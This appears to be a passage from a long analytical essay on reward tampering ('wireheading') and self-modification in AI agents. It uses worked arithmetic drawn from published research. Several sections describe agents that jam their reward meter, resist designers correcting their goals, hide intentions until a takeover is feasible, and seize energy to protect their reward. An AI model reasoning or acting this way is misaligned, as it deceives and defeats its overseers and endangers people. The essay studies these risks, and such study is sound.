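The difference is easy to see if the laboratory's agent has a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99. A constant utility per step is then worth ten times that amount in total. Experiments yield 0.6 per step, so continuing to work is worth 6. The agent can instead rewrite its utility function so that idleness yields 1 per step. This example ignores the step spent on rewriting.

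The hedonistic agent scores the idle future with the new utility function, so it values rewriting at 10 and working at 6, and it rewrites itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by this agent's way of calculating, no policy does better than always choosing the utility function that returns 1, because that gives the highest possible total.

The realistic agent predicts that its successor would be idle and scores that idleness with its current function. Rewriting itself is worth 0 and working is worth 6, so it keeps working.

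The ignorant agent also uses its present function, but it expects to continue working after the edit, so it values both options at 6 and is indifferent between them. If it chooses the edit, it becomes idle and scores 0 by the original function. An ignorant agent might also damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover as having modified itself if it runs into a rock and damages its computer, because the damage changes how it acts afterwards.

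Foresight alone does not protect an agent from wireheading. Everitt and colleagues note that the result for hedonistic agents holds even if the agent correctly predicts its successor's actions. The laboratory's hedonistic agent could foresee every idle day and still value each one at 1. To refuse the edit for the right reason, an agent has to predict the consequences and judge them by its present goal.

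A realistic agent accepts some edits to itself. If a faster planning program would raise the value of experiments to 0.7 per step and leave the goal unchanged, adopting it is worth 7, compared with 6 for keeping the old one. Designers therefore don't need to penalise self-modification, and a penalty might also prevent useful improvements.

Everitt and colleagues call the finding that realistic agents perform well "nearly tautological", because they define a realistic agent as one that maximises the expected value of the original utility function, which is also their measure of performance. Their theorem still adds to an earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, who had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They show that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

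Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might realise that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, and might then choose easier ones. Of the three definitions, this fits the hedonistic agent. A realistic agent could have the same insight, but it would evaluate the easier goal with its present utility function and reject it. The insight is therefore dangerous only in an agent that already counts fulfilling a future goal as success.

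Designers do not get a realistic agent automatically. Everitt and colleagues conclude that agents built to optimise the utility of each time step, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is more reassuring about the reinforcement learners of its time. These agents may wirehead, but they may also never become superintelligent, because they do not model themselves and so cannot protect or improve their own hardware. This reasoning would not apply to a reward-seeking agent that does model itself.

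Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would hurt their present goals. He calls this argument speculative. In the worked example, the realistic agent avoids wireheading for the second reason, but more intelligence would only make the hedonistic agent better at finding the edit.

### When the world rewards a change

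The theorem about realistic agents assumes that what the agent observes next does not depend on how it has modified itself. It therefore does not cover cases where someone inspects the agent's code and pays the agent to change it, as in Omohundro's example of a poor system that sells part of its goal to a marketer.

Orseau and Ring published two papers in 2011, one on the delusion box and one on self-modification. According to Yampolskiy, they found in the second that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify their own code under pressure from the environment, because doing so maximises their utility. Only an agent whose sole goal is to preserve its original code is certain to refuse. The knowledge-seeking agent had no lasting use for the delusion box, so a goal that protects an agent from deceiving itself does not necessarily stop it from changing its code when that would increase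 its utility.

This does not contradict the theorem. Suppose the laboratory's realistic agent values completed experiments, and a rival laboratory offers to run experiments worth 0.8 per step forever if the agent becomes idle. Under the agent's present goal, the offer is worth 8 and continuing to work is worth 6, so the agent should accept if it trusts the rival. It would give up its goal because doing so leads to more of the experiments it values. Such bargains could leave an agent with almost any new goal, including one that refers to a reward signal, but only if somebody else wants the change and can offer enough in return.

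### Goal preservation protects bad goals too

The chess agent that will not replace its utility function may still modify the chess program so that it receives high reward without winning. This leaves the utility function alone and changes the observations that the function scores. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem does not cover this case. They reserve the word "wireheading" for this kind of interference and treat hedonistic self-modification as something different.

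Suppose the laboratory's agent can keep working, rewrite its own goal and become idle, or jam the meter at 1 and become idle. With a discount factor of 0.9, and ignoring the effort of making the change, different agents would value these options as follows.

| Agent | Continue to work | Rewrite its goal, then do nothing | Jam the meter, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, values completed experiments | 6 | 0 | 0 |
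| Realistic, values the reward signal | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Ignorant, values completed experiments | 6 | 6 (mistakenly) | 0 |
| Hedonistic, starts out valuing the reward signal | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The second row matters most for the argument about the biosphere. This agent's present goal counts meter readings. It refuses to rewrite that goal because its successor would do no work and the meter would read 0. The same goal then leads it to jam the meter, so it wireheads even though its goal is perfectly stable.

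An agent that already values the signal therefore doesn't need the ability to rewrite itself in order to wirehead. Self-modification still matters, because a realistic agent would keep valuing the signal through every upgrade. Becoming more intelligent would give it no reason to abandon this crude goal, since a successor that cared about experiments for their own sake would stop protecting the jammed meter.

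The agent would also resist anyone else who tried to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues list this as a problem with realistic agents, which will resist if their designers specify the first utility function incorrectly and later want to correct it. Omohundro's chess robot would resist even a harmless change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. In the laboratory, a technician who wanted to restore the value of experiments would threaten to reduce the agent's expected total from 10 to 6, as measured by its current utility function.

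Two other useful features are at risk in the same way. Designers might want an agent's utility function to improve as the agent learns what they value. If the learning works by replacing the present function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop it. Designers might also build in extra exploration, but the agent may remove it because it usually lowers expected utility.

Designers should have the agent judge edits to itself by its present goal, and that goal should refer to the right thing. Current-reward-function optimisation, one of the proposed countermeasures, meets the first requirement by having the agent use its current reward function to judge any change to that function.

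### When one component becomes too capable

So far the agent has been a single decision-maker with a single goal. In *Superintelligence and wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong argues that even an agent with a utility function about the real world might wirehead if one of its components improves faster than the others.

He divides an agent into five modules. One interprets evidence about the world, a second suggests plans, and a third predicts their outcomes. A valuation module then rates the predicted outcomes, and a decision module normally just picks the plan with the highest rating.

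Suppose somebody makes the decision module much more capable, and it becomes good at predicting the ratings. If it aims at high ratings in general, it may choose plans that cause the valuation module to give artificially high ratings later, or it may rewire that module directly. It would then have a reason to protect the altered module and keep the ratings high. The agent's official goal would still be about the world, but one of its parts would be treating the ratings as a reward signal.

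Armstrong also describes a less deliberate failure. A prediction module might use rough rules that work well until it has enough computing power to apply them to trillions of possibilities. Its crude model of a person might then match things everywhere, leading it to predict that rocks and waterfalls will answer questions. An agent with such a module would probably be useless but harmless. If the valuation module failed in the same way while the rest still worked well, the agent would competently pursue nearly random values. Armstrong is willing to call this a form of wireheading, but under the definition used here it is a malfunction, because the agent is not seeking reward.

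A reply to the post questions why the decision module would try to influence future ratings, since its job is to choose well now and even a difficult search for the best present action gives it no reason to do so. It also questions why the other modules would seek more resources, since each has a particular prediction or search problem to solve, and the valuation module would still have to approve any plan to acquire resources. The reply adds that replacing one part of a system with a different one often causes bad behaviour in engineering generally, and that this need not involve wireheading.

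Given this objection, Armstrong's argument depends on how the decision module is built or trained. If the module considers only the present choice, it gains nothing from corrupting later ratings. If it is trained to achieve high ratings over a long period, it has the same incentive as an agent that values its reward signal. Eurisko's parasitic rule is a small real example of a component that benefited from false ratings, but only because it happened to do something the system rated highly, not because it planned ahead.

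### Agents that make mistakes

An agent that judges edits by its present goal may still misjudge their effects. Gandhi can refuse the pill because he knows what it does, but Yampolskiy points out that a real agent that finds a pill has to work out what it does and may get it wrong.

He imagines an agent that correctly analyses the consequences of changing its reward function 99% of the time. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions per second, he concludes that this error rate would lead it astray as soon as somebody turned it on.

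If errors are independent, the chance of getting through 100 such decisions without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 1,000 decisions it is about 0.004%. But to reach his conclusion, Yampolskiy counts every decision the machine makes as a decision about its reward function. A machine could make trillions of routine decisions and rarely consider editing its goal. He also assumes that every error leads to a harmful edit, although some errors would lead the machine to reject a good one. If an agent considered 1,000 edits and had a one in a million chance of a harmful mistake each time, the overall risk would be about 0.1%. Omohundro expects agents to consider edits very carefully, because a subtle change to a goal could affect everything they do afterwards.

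Whether Yampolskiy's worry is serious therefore depends on the number of edits and the error rate, and nobody knows either figure because no such machine exists. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) extends the model of Everitt and colleagues to agents with small imperfections and works out how bad the results could get.

The dangerous imperfection is in choosing actions. Suppose an agent always knows its goal and understands the world, but accepts plans whose discounted total is up to ε below the best possible. If it can modify itself, then at step t its expected loss of future utility, compared with an agent that still used the original policy, can be as large as

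the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

The second quantity is the largest total that any agent can have. The first grows exponentially with time because of discounting. From the first step, a loss of size L at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × L. The agent therefore tolerates a future loss as long as this discounted figure is no more than ε, so later losses can be larger.

With a discount factor of 0.9, honest work in the laboratory is worth 6 from any step onwards. Suppose the agent tolerates a loss of 0.1 and considers an edit that will leave its work unchanged for 39 steps, then make it permanently idle. Discounted to the first step, the loss is 6 × 0.9³⁹, or just under 0.1, so the agent may accept the edit. When it becomes idle at step 40, the designers lose all the remaining value of its work, which is 6 at that point.

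An agent that couldn't modify itself would not deteriorate in this way if it stayed within 0.1 of the best plan in every situation, because it would still apply that standard at step 40. The self-modifying agent may by then have replaced itself with a successor that does not apply it.

More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. If an agent tolerates losing 1% of the largest possible total, the formula allows it to lose everything by step 45 with a discount factor of 0.9, but not until about step 460 with a factor of 0.99.

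Tětek and colleagues get a different result for agents that choose perfectly but have slightly inaccurate knowledge. If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time. With an error of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. If the agent's predictions of the next observation are wrong by at most 0.01 in probability, the bound is about 1.65. The loss also has a fixed bound if the agent discounts the future too steeply. These losses do not grow with time, because the agent keeps acting on the same nearly correct knowledge and rejects edits that look worse by that knowledge.

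This is little comfort if the agent values its reward signal. When the meter reads 1 and nobody is doing any experiments, the agent's utility function is wrong by the full 1 point, which is the largest possible error, so the error does not have to accumulate. The bound then becomes 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20, which guarantees nothing because it is more than the largest possible total.

These figures are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that their results do not imply that every such agent will perform so badly. They assume an agent that can make any edit at any time. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to edit itself, but they leave that question open. The exponential loss matters only to people who discount the distant future less than the agent does. Designers often would, since they may add discounting only to make planning easier. The mathematics does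 not show that an agent would drift towards wireheading in particular, and it could instead end up idle or pursuing some other goal.

Their model also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. Correction is the obvious remedy for gradual drift, because the designers might notice the first signs before the losses become large. But if the drift produces a successor that plans well and judges edits by its own present goal, that successor will defend the altered goal against its designers, as Omohundro's chess robot defends chess. The designers would then have to correct the agent before it could resist.

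## Why would an agent with maximum reward want anything more?

A realistic agent that values its reward signal will jam the meter at 1, where it stays whatever the agent does, and will go on valuing the signal afterwards. If the signal had no upper limit, the agent could use more memory to store a larger number. But a bounded reward has a highest possible value at each step, so no amount of matter, energy or computing power can make the meter read higher. It isn't obvious why such an agent would do anything more, let alone destroy the living world.

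### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked on Twitter that a superintelligent AI won't "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, who avoids effort whenever he can. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known example is a machine that harms everyone in order to make paperclips.

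The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* turns the joke into an argument. Suppose somebody tells a machine to maximise smiles. It could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but it could also corrupt the cameras that count smiles, raise the counter in its memory, or bribe a person to change its source code. The last three are quicker and more likely to work, and a machine clever enough to convert the solar system would be clever enough to find one of them.

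A shorter post, *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, concludes that the most common failure of advanced AI would be to "brick" itself. The machine would find its reward number, raise it in a loop, and lose interest in everything else, including commands. Eurisko failed in roughly this way when it changed its standards and did nothing until morning. Tomasik gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a light bulb forever. He expects simple reinforcement learners that stumble on such a trick to get stuck and accomplish little of importance.

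According to *The Lebowski Theorem*, most alignment researchers reject Bach's argument for a reason Omohundro gave: a machine that wants to win chess games has no use for a false count of wins. The post also gives a good reply for Bach's side, that designers who can make a machine understand winning so well that it refuses every way of cheating should also be able to make it understand what counts as a catastrophe. But designers have many chances to get a safeguard wrong, and one mistake could be enough to cause one.

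Omohundro's reply doesn't cover the agent that matters most here, one that values the reward signal itself. Bach is probably right that such an agent would tamper with the signal before trying to take over the solar system.

But that only explains how the agent gets its reward. "Bother" and "harder" suggest a machine that dislikes effort, and one commenter on the post asks whether the theorem assumes a lazy AI. Nothing in the definition of a reward maximiser makes it lazy. A jammed meter gives the agent 1 per step whether it rests or builds a wall around the meter. The agent has no reason to prefer resting, so it will choose whichever makes the meter more likely to read 1 later.

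Another commenter points out that if the machine rested, its owners would turn it off within days. If the machine built a second AI to look after its reward before resting, it could stay at maximum reward until the sun burned out.

### Keeping the reward

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an agent that aims to maximise the time-discounted integral of its future reward signal, which is the continuous version of the discounted total used here. John Danaher summarises the discussion for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. Bostrom accepts that the agent would seize its reward circuit and clamp the signal at maximum strength, but he doesn't think it would then stop. Danaher compares it to a junkie, who may devote great effort and ingenuity to getting the next fix. The agent would care only about the signal, and would take control of all available resources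 for the signal's sake.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion. An agent with a goal that looks harmless turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves the goal.

An agent whose reward is already at its maximum could use more resources to protect it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) rejects as entirely unwarranted the idea that a superintelligence without rivals would be satisfied with enough computing power to run its own mind and perhaps a virtual world to live in. This is partly because extra resources can always go into backup systems and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space, such as its home planet, would have reasons to collect resources from everywhere else. It could use them to compute how best to use the region and to build ever stronger defences around it. The same reasoning applies to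 an agent that cares only about the small piece of hardware that registers its reward.

Bostrom argues that giving the agent a fixed target, such as a million paperclips, would not solve the problem, because a sensible Bayesian agent would never be completely sure that it had reached the target. Such an agent adjusts its probabilities as evidence comes in, but it has only its senses to go on, and they might be wrong. In the 2012 paper, he imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification.

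Suppose this agent thinks there is a one in a billion chance that it has miscounted, and that another inspection would halve this chance, raising its probability of success by one in two billion. That gain seems far too small to justify building an inspection plant, but an agent that maximises expected utility has no rule for ignoring small differences, so it would still prefer building the plant to doing nothing. Bostrom adds that the agent would continue only if testing had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility.

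The laboratory's agent has a different doubt. It values the number on the meter and can read it directly, so it doesn't need to check that anything exists in the world. It is unsure only about future numbers, because somebody could unplug the meter tomorrow, however long it has read 1.

A designer could also tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom answers that nobody can guarantee the agent would reach 95% in a way people would find sensible. Danaher doesn't know what to make of this reply, because it brings in so many possibilities that are hard to judge. He allows that outlandish plans may or may not become probable with an advanced AI. His hesitation seems fair, because being unable to rule out an extravagant plan is not yet a reason to expect one.

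The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects such scenarios entirely. The online reading group's summary *Superintelligence 12* quotes his complaint that they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He says that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. Bostrom agrees on that point, and argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The machine he describes would seek power because power helps it protect its reward signal, not because it wants to dominate. Pinker's objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument unless that much protection isn't worth having, which depends on how much risk it removes.

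### A fortress around the camera

Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about energy in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. After its test with the piece of paper, the agent in their magic-box example cares only about the number its camera sees. They conclude that it will never stop trying to increase the chance that the camera will always see a 1. Asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans could all damage the camera, and more energy can always reduce the danger. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

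According to the University of Oxford account, the agent would "absolutely" spend an extraordinary amount of energy to prevent a comet from hitting its sensors. People need some of the same energy for things like growing food. If the agent wins the competition for that energy, they starve, whether or not it is hostile to them. It might remove anyone who could take the paper away from the camera even earlier, because they are a bigger danger than a comet.

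The same account explains why comparing the agent to a drug addict is misleading. Drugs can impair an addict's thinking, but showing a 1 to an agent's camera should not impair the agent's, so it can plan as well after the tampering as before.

This argument assumes that more energy always makes the reward safer and that the agent will accept any increase in safety, however small. The first assumption is doubtful when the fortress is already large. A bigger fortress has more parts that can fail, and it may need many subordinate machines, any of which could malfunction or pursue other goals. These added risks could outweigh the protection gained from further defences.

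Bostrom makes a related concession in a footnote to the 2012 paper, where he lists reasons a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology. The technology might take too many resources for what it achieves. If the superintelligence wasn't certain of its internal stability, it might also avoid technologies that could threaten that stability. In another footnote he suggests that a superintelligence might think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence. If it were in one, seizing all the energy on its simulated Earth wouldn't protect it from whoever was running it.

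### What is a smaller risk worth?

The claim about choice can be checked with a little arithmetic. Suppose the laboratory's agent has jammed the meter and receives 1 at every step. Let h be the chance, at each step, that it loses this reward for good. It receives 1 now, has a chance of 1 − h of still receiving it at the next step, a chance of (1 − h)² at the step after that, and so on. Without discounting, its expected total is

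1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … = 1/h

If the risk h is one in a million, the total is 1,000,000. Halving the risk doubles the total to 2,000,000, and halving it again gives 4,000,000. For such an agent, further protection never becomes less valuable, however safe the reward already is, so it would care even about rare threats such as comets. If the engineering claim is true, Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is hard to avoid.

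With a discount factor γ, the expected total is

1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

When γ is 0.99 and h is one in a million, the agent's expected total is about 99.99, compared with 100 if there were no risk. Removing every remaining danger would raise the total by only about 0.01%, or a hundredth of the reward for a single step. The gain is small because the agent gives very little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away, and the loss is unlikely to come that soon.

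The gain from removing all risk, as a fraction of the present total, is γh/(1 − γ). It therefore grows with the agent's patience.

| Discount factor | Expected total when h is one in a million | Expected total with no risk | Gain from removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.99 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.9999 | 9,901 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.999999 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000,000 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

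The agent's gain from a fortress depends on how far ahead it looks compared with how long it could expect to keep its reward without one. Whether a step lasts a second or a year makes little difference. If the agent looks ahead 100 years and would expect to lose the reward in about a million years without a fortress, it has little to gain from building one.

However, even a gain of 0.01% is enough to make an agent expand if expansion doesn't lower its reward. That might well be the case here, because the jammed meter doesn't drop when the agent burns fuel, clears a forest or works all night. A person probably wouldn't pave over a valley to make a bank account 0.01% safer, because people value other things, such as the valley, but this agent has nothing else to weigh against the gain.

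Any loss of reward while building the defences changes the result. If the agent had to let the meter fall to 0.98 for one step while it built them, it would lose 0.02, about twice the most it could gain from them.

The risk of failure matters even more. Suppose taking control of everything would remove all future risk, but a failed attempt would immediately end the agent's reward. With a chance of failure f, the plan is worth 100 × (1 − f), compared with 99.99 for staying put. The agent should try it only if f is below about one in 10,000. Even a takeover with a 99% chance of success would be a bad bet, because the agent would risk nearly everything for almost no gain.

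The agent will accept much worse odds if it is already in danger. When h is one in a thousand, staying put is worth only about 91, and a takeover is worthwhile with up to a 9% chance of failure. People are likely to be the main danger, at least at first. An agent that expects them to find the jammed meter therefore has far more reason to move against them than one they cannot stop.

An agent that doesn't discount future reward at all should accept a plan with a 99% chance of failure if success would make its reward more than a hundred times safer. Such an agent is the most dangerous kind if it is powerful, but if it isn't powerful yet, its readiness to gamble makes it more likely to attempt something that people notice and can stop.

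*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, without discounting. It proves that, under certain conditions, reward functions tend to give these agents an incentive to seek power. It then speculates that the best policies tend to seek nearly all available resources, and that such decision-making would therefore tend to conflict with human interests.

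Suppose an agent has jammed its reward meter at the maximum and wants the highest average reward over unlimited time. If its chance of losing the reward, h, stays the same at every step, it will eventually lose the reward and its average will be zero, whether h is one in a hundred or one in a trillion. It can expect more than zero only if it keeps reducing h fast enough to have some chance of never losing the reward, so it could never treat its defences as finished. For instance, if h starts at 1% and halves at every step, the reward has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

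Researchers disagree about how much the theorems establish. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* presents five challenges to recent results of this type, including a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In any case, a theorem about what tends to be optimal across many possible reward functions can't replace estimates of h, of the agent's patience, and of what a particular agent would lose by expanding.

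### Why the agent might wait

An agent that jams the meter while technicians still check it every day will not keep its reward for long. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could lead to deception. It compares the agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The cub does its tricks, but once it is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer and ignore what the trainer wants.

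The argument applies to an agent that maximises the sum of its expected rewards from now until the end of time. Such an agent has to tamper with its reward and then stop people from turning it off or undoing the tampering. It also needs electricity and replacement parts. Securing these might mean taking control of much of human society and its economic infrastructure, and perhaps disempowering or eliminating people.

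If the operators discovered the tampering too early, they would shut the agent down. The agent should therefore wait to tamper until it has a workable plan for taking over, and meanwhile hide its intentions and acquire power. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the rewards available after a takeover could be so much greater that the agent might pursue ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had described the same danger as an incentive to gain arbitrary "power" to intervene in the provision of reward.

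The laboratory's agent can earn a total of 60 by doing experiments. Suppose that if it jams the meter now, the technicians have a 5% chance at each step of finding out and shutting the agent down for good. Jamming is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95), or about 17, so the agent does much better by working. Jamming is better only if the chance of discovery is below about 0.67% per step.

Suppose the agent expects that in 100 steps it will be able to secure the meter completely. If it works honestly until then and jams the meter afterwards, its total is about 75, the highest of the three plans. For the first 100 steps, nobody can tell this plan from honest work by looking at the results.

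Bostrom calls such a change of behaviour a treacherous turn. An AI may learn what its programmers meant in order to pretend to care about it, and drop the pretence once it is strong enough to resist them. Danaher warns that claims about treacherous turns create significant problems for what we can know. One problem is that if a deceptive agent would also behave well, years of good behaviour are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

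Waiting isn't always the best plan, though, because developers often replace their systems and an agent that expects replacement has less to gain from patience. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each step that the laboratory will retire the agent, and that it values everything after its retirement at zero. A future of honest work is then worth only about 30, and jamming the meter is worthwhile if the chance of losing the reward is below about 2.3% per step, more than three times the earlier limit. An agent that expects replacement would therefore take risks that a secure agent would avoid, and its overseers might catch it.

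The agent also has to estimate the risk correctly. If it thinks the technicians have a 0.5% chance of noticing when the chance is really 5%, it will jam the meter too soon. Agents of moderate ability would presumably make such mistakes, so the first sign of this reasoning that anyone sees is unlikely to be a successful deception. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would need an advanced understanding of computing and machine learning to foresee the benefits of tampering without having tried it. They also accept that present AI may not have the intelligence or the means to overpower humanity, but they consider it dangerous to assume this will last.

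Proponents of this account assume that the agent is motivated by reward, which is a disputed claim about what training does to real networks. They also say that a trained agent keeps pursuing the rewards it anticipates even if none arrive once it is in use. This leaves a gap, because an agent used without a reward channel has no reward signal to tamper with or protect. For the account to apply, the agent would have to expect that writing a high number into some memory location still counts as reward, or build a new channel for itself.

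### What the argument needs

An agent that has locked its reward at the maximum threatens the biosphere only if something that can still plan survives the tampering. The agent must also care about reward at later steps, be able to expand while losing little or no reward, and be strong enough to overcome people who resist. If any of these conditions fails, a harmless breakdown like the one Bach expects becomes more likely.

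The condition about later steps fails for a myopic agent, which counts only the present step or a short episode. *Superintelligence 12* also mentions that risk-averse preferences and goals that take few resources to fulfil make large investments in infrastructure less attractive. But discounting doesn't by itself set a date after which an agent stops expanding. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, while the speed of light limits its growth to a much slower rate. He argues that, from today's point of view, the resources needed to launch another probe in a hundred million years are discounted by the same factor as the benefit, so if a launch is worthwhile now, it can be worthwhile then too.

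He adds that this is true up to a constant factor, which can be important. The agent uses resources when it launches a probe, but benefits only after the probe has arrived and built something. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit that comes 1,000 steps after launch counts for about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. An agent that rejects the probe today for this reason will also reject it on every later day.

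Whether expansion takes few resources depends on technology. Bostrom bases his claim that it does on self-replicating spacecraft, because an agent that could build and launch one successful probe would get a large part of the observable universe for the resources used on that probe. He accepts that agents without such technology may often find expansion not worth the resources. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power.

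An agent therefore has to get through a period in which expansion takes a lot of resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses an economic model to examine this period. It agrees with Bostrom that an agent which can never be certain of having reached its goal could consume all resources. But in its model, the agent must invest resources to gain the power to take more from others, just as it would invest in better ways of making paperclips. It must first take enough from weak people to be able to take from stronger ones. The catastrophe in this model comes from the agent's investment in becoming the most powerful party, and can happen even if it never puts everything it owns into paperclips.

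The agent can start this climb without risk only if it can safely take resources from the weakest person. According to the paper, philosophers usually explain the first step by the AI's ability to persuade people or trade services with them. That is plausible, since people already give computers access to money and equipment in return for useful work. But every later stage carries some risk of discovery. If the climb has ten stages, each with a 1% chance of exposing the agent and ending its reward, the agent has about a 90% chance of reaching the top. The agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a nearly secure meter needed a 99.99% chance, so it should stay where it is. A very patient agent, or one that expected people to find its jammed meter soon, might still climb.

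Cohen addresses the condition about strength in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, where he defines "dangerously advanced" AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to. He writes that taking over the world appears to be hard, and that he doesn't expect human-level AI to present an existential risk except by helping to create something more advanced. To survive once people notice something is wrong, the AI would have to withstand even conventional weapons.

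The argument about energy assumes that an agent can gain this much power and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest. Cohen gives a 15% chance that the first assumption fails for at least 10% of very advanced agents, and a 5% chance that the second fails for at least 1% of them. These low figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because he defines the agents in question as able to take over the world. They don't measure how likely anyone is to build such an agent, or how long people would have to react to weaker systems that try to take over and fail.

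The contest may also involve more than one AI. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), competition among AIs increases the share of resources that people receive for their cooperation, but it affects only the price of what people supply and does not create demand for it. If several wireheaded agents needed human workers to run their power stations, they might have to bid against one another. Once they had machines that did the work better, people would have nothing to sell them. Rivals would also endanger each other's meters, which could make each of them devote more resources to defence. Bostrom says the strategic considerations between superintelligences are complicated and that nobody fully understands them.

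The last condition is that whatever remains after the tampering can still plan, and this depends on where the agent interferes. If it jams the meter, its planning program is intact. If a hedonistic agent instead rewrites its utility function to return 1 whatever happens, its successor will be the clearest example of Bach's harmless machine. It will be indifferent between all futures, including those in which somebody turns it off, so it will have no reason to prevent that.

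In that case, the danger comes before the agent edits its goal. A hedonistic agent that plans ahead might value the steps after its own shutdown at 0, because no utility function would be running to score them. It would then have a reason to protect itself before rewriting its goal. The second AI that the commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* described would serve this purpose, since it could keep guarding the machine after the machine had no motivation left to act.

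An agent that judges actions by its present forecasts will not edit those forecasts to predict no danger, although the edit looks much easier than building a fortress and so seems to favour Bach. The agent will see that the comets and technicians would be as dangerous as before, and that it would no longer be watching for them. It will reject the edit for the same reason that a realistic agent refuses to change its goal. Only an agent that cared about its later predictions, whether or not they were accurate, would make the edit and leave itself unprotected.

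Perhaps most wireheading machines would disable themselves, as Bach's supporters expect, but their owners would still want useful machines. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* suggests that developers would respond by making the reward increasingly hard to reach, and that these safeguards would become less effective as the machines became more intelligent. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* describes a similar selection effect among civilisations. Wireheading might explain why nobody has seen any sign of aliens, but if only some members of a civilisation wirehead themselves, the others can still explore space. Similarly, developers would scrap the idle machines and keep building until they had one that kept working after it found its reward, or one that had learned to hide what it had found. However, developers would also learn about another route to the reward from each machine that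 disabled itself, while such failures still did little harm.

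## What could be gained by turning living matter into computers?

A machine that has taken control of its reward and continues to plan would gain from more matter and energy only if they raised its reward or made that reward more secure. Extra matter might let it store a larger number or collect its reward more often. More computing power might help it find and defeat threats, and more energy could run its computers and defences. The gain depends on which numbers its reward function can output and which rewards its goal includes.

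### Larger numbers

Yampolskiy's example of a machine that turns the universe into memory applies only to a reward with no upper limit. A register of n bits can store whole-number rewards up to 2^n − 1, so each added bit roughly doubles the highest possible reward. For example, the maximum is 255 with eight bits and 511 with nine.

Discounting hardly restrains such an agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, it should give up all its reward for up to 68 steps to add a single bit, because 2 × 0.99⁶⁸ is slightly more than 1. If it could keep the old register full while it built the new one, it could add bits forever without losing any reward.

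*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 3 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. If every atom stored one bit, the register could hold a number close to 2^(3 × 10⁴⁰).

But an agent doesn't need a register of that size to represent a number that large. The expression 10^(10^100) represents a far larger number with a handful of symbols. If the reward function accepts such expressions, a few bytes of memory would be enough to represent a larger reward than a register made from the whole biosphere could hold.

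With a compact notation, an agent can store its first enormous reward in little memory, but it still has an incentive to collect more memory. In any notation, n bits have only 2^n arrangements, so there is a largest number that n bits can express. With a longer expression the agent can write a larger number, and in a compact notation one extra symbol may multiply the reward by far more than two.

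Programs usually store a reward in a fixed format, so extra memory would not let an agent record a larger one. In *AIXIjs*, for example, spare memory would not have raised the reward from the tampering tile. The common 64-bit floating-point format has a maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. An agent could write that value at once, and would then have the same problem as an agent with a bounded reward.

The agent could also rewrite the program to accept longer numbers. A realistic agent would gain nothing from this edit if its present goal counts only what the 64-bit format can express. A hedonistic agent might still make the edit, since it would count the longer numbers. An agent would therefore have reason to turn forests into memory only if its reward is unbounded and either its number format can grow or it values changing the format.

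### More frequent rewards

One can reconstruct a second argument from how an agent adds up its reward. Even if the meter never reads more than 1, the agent might get a higher total by receiving rewards more often or in more places.

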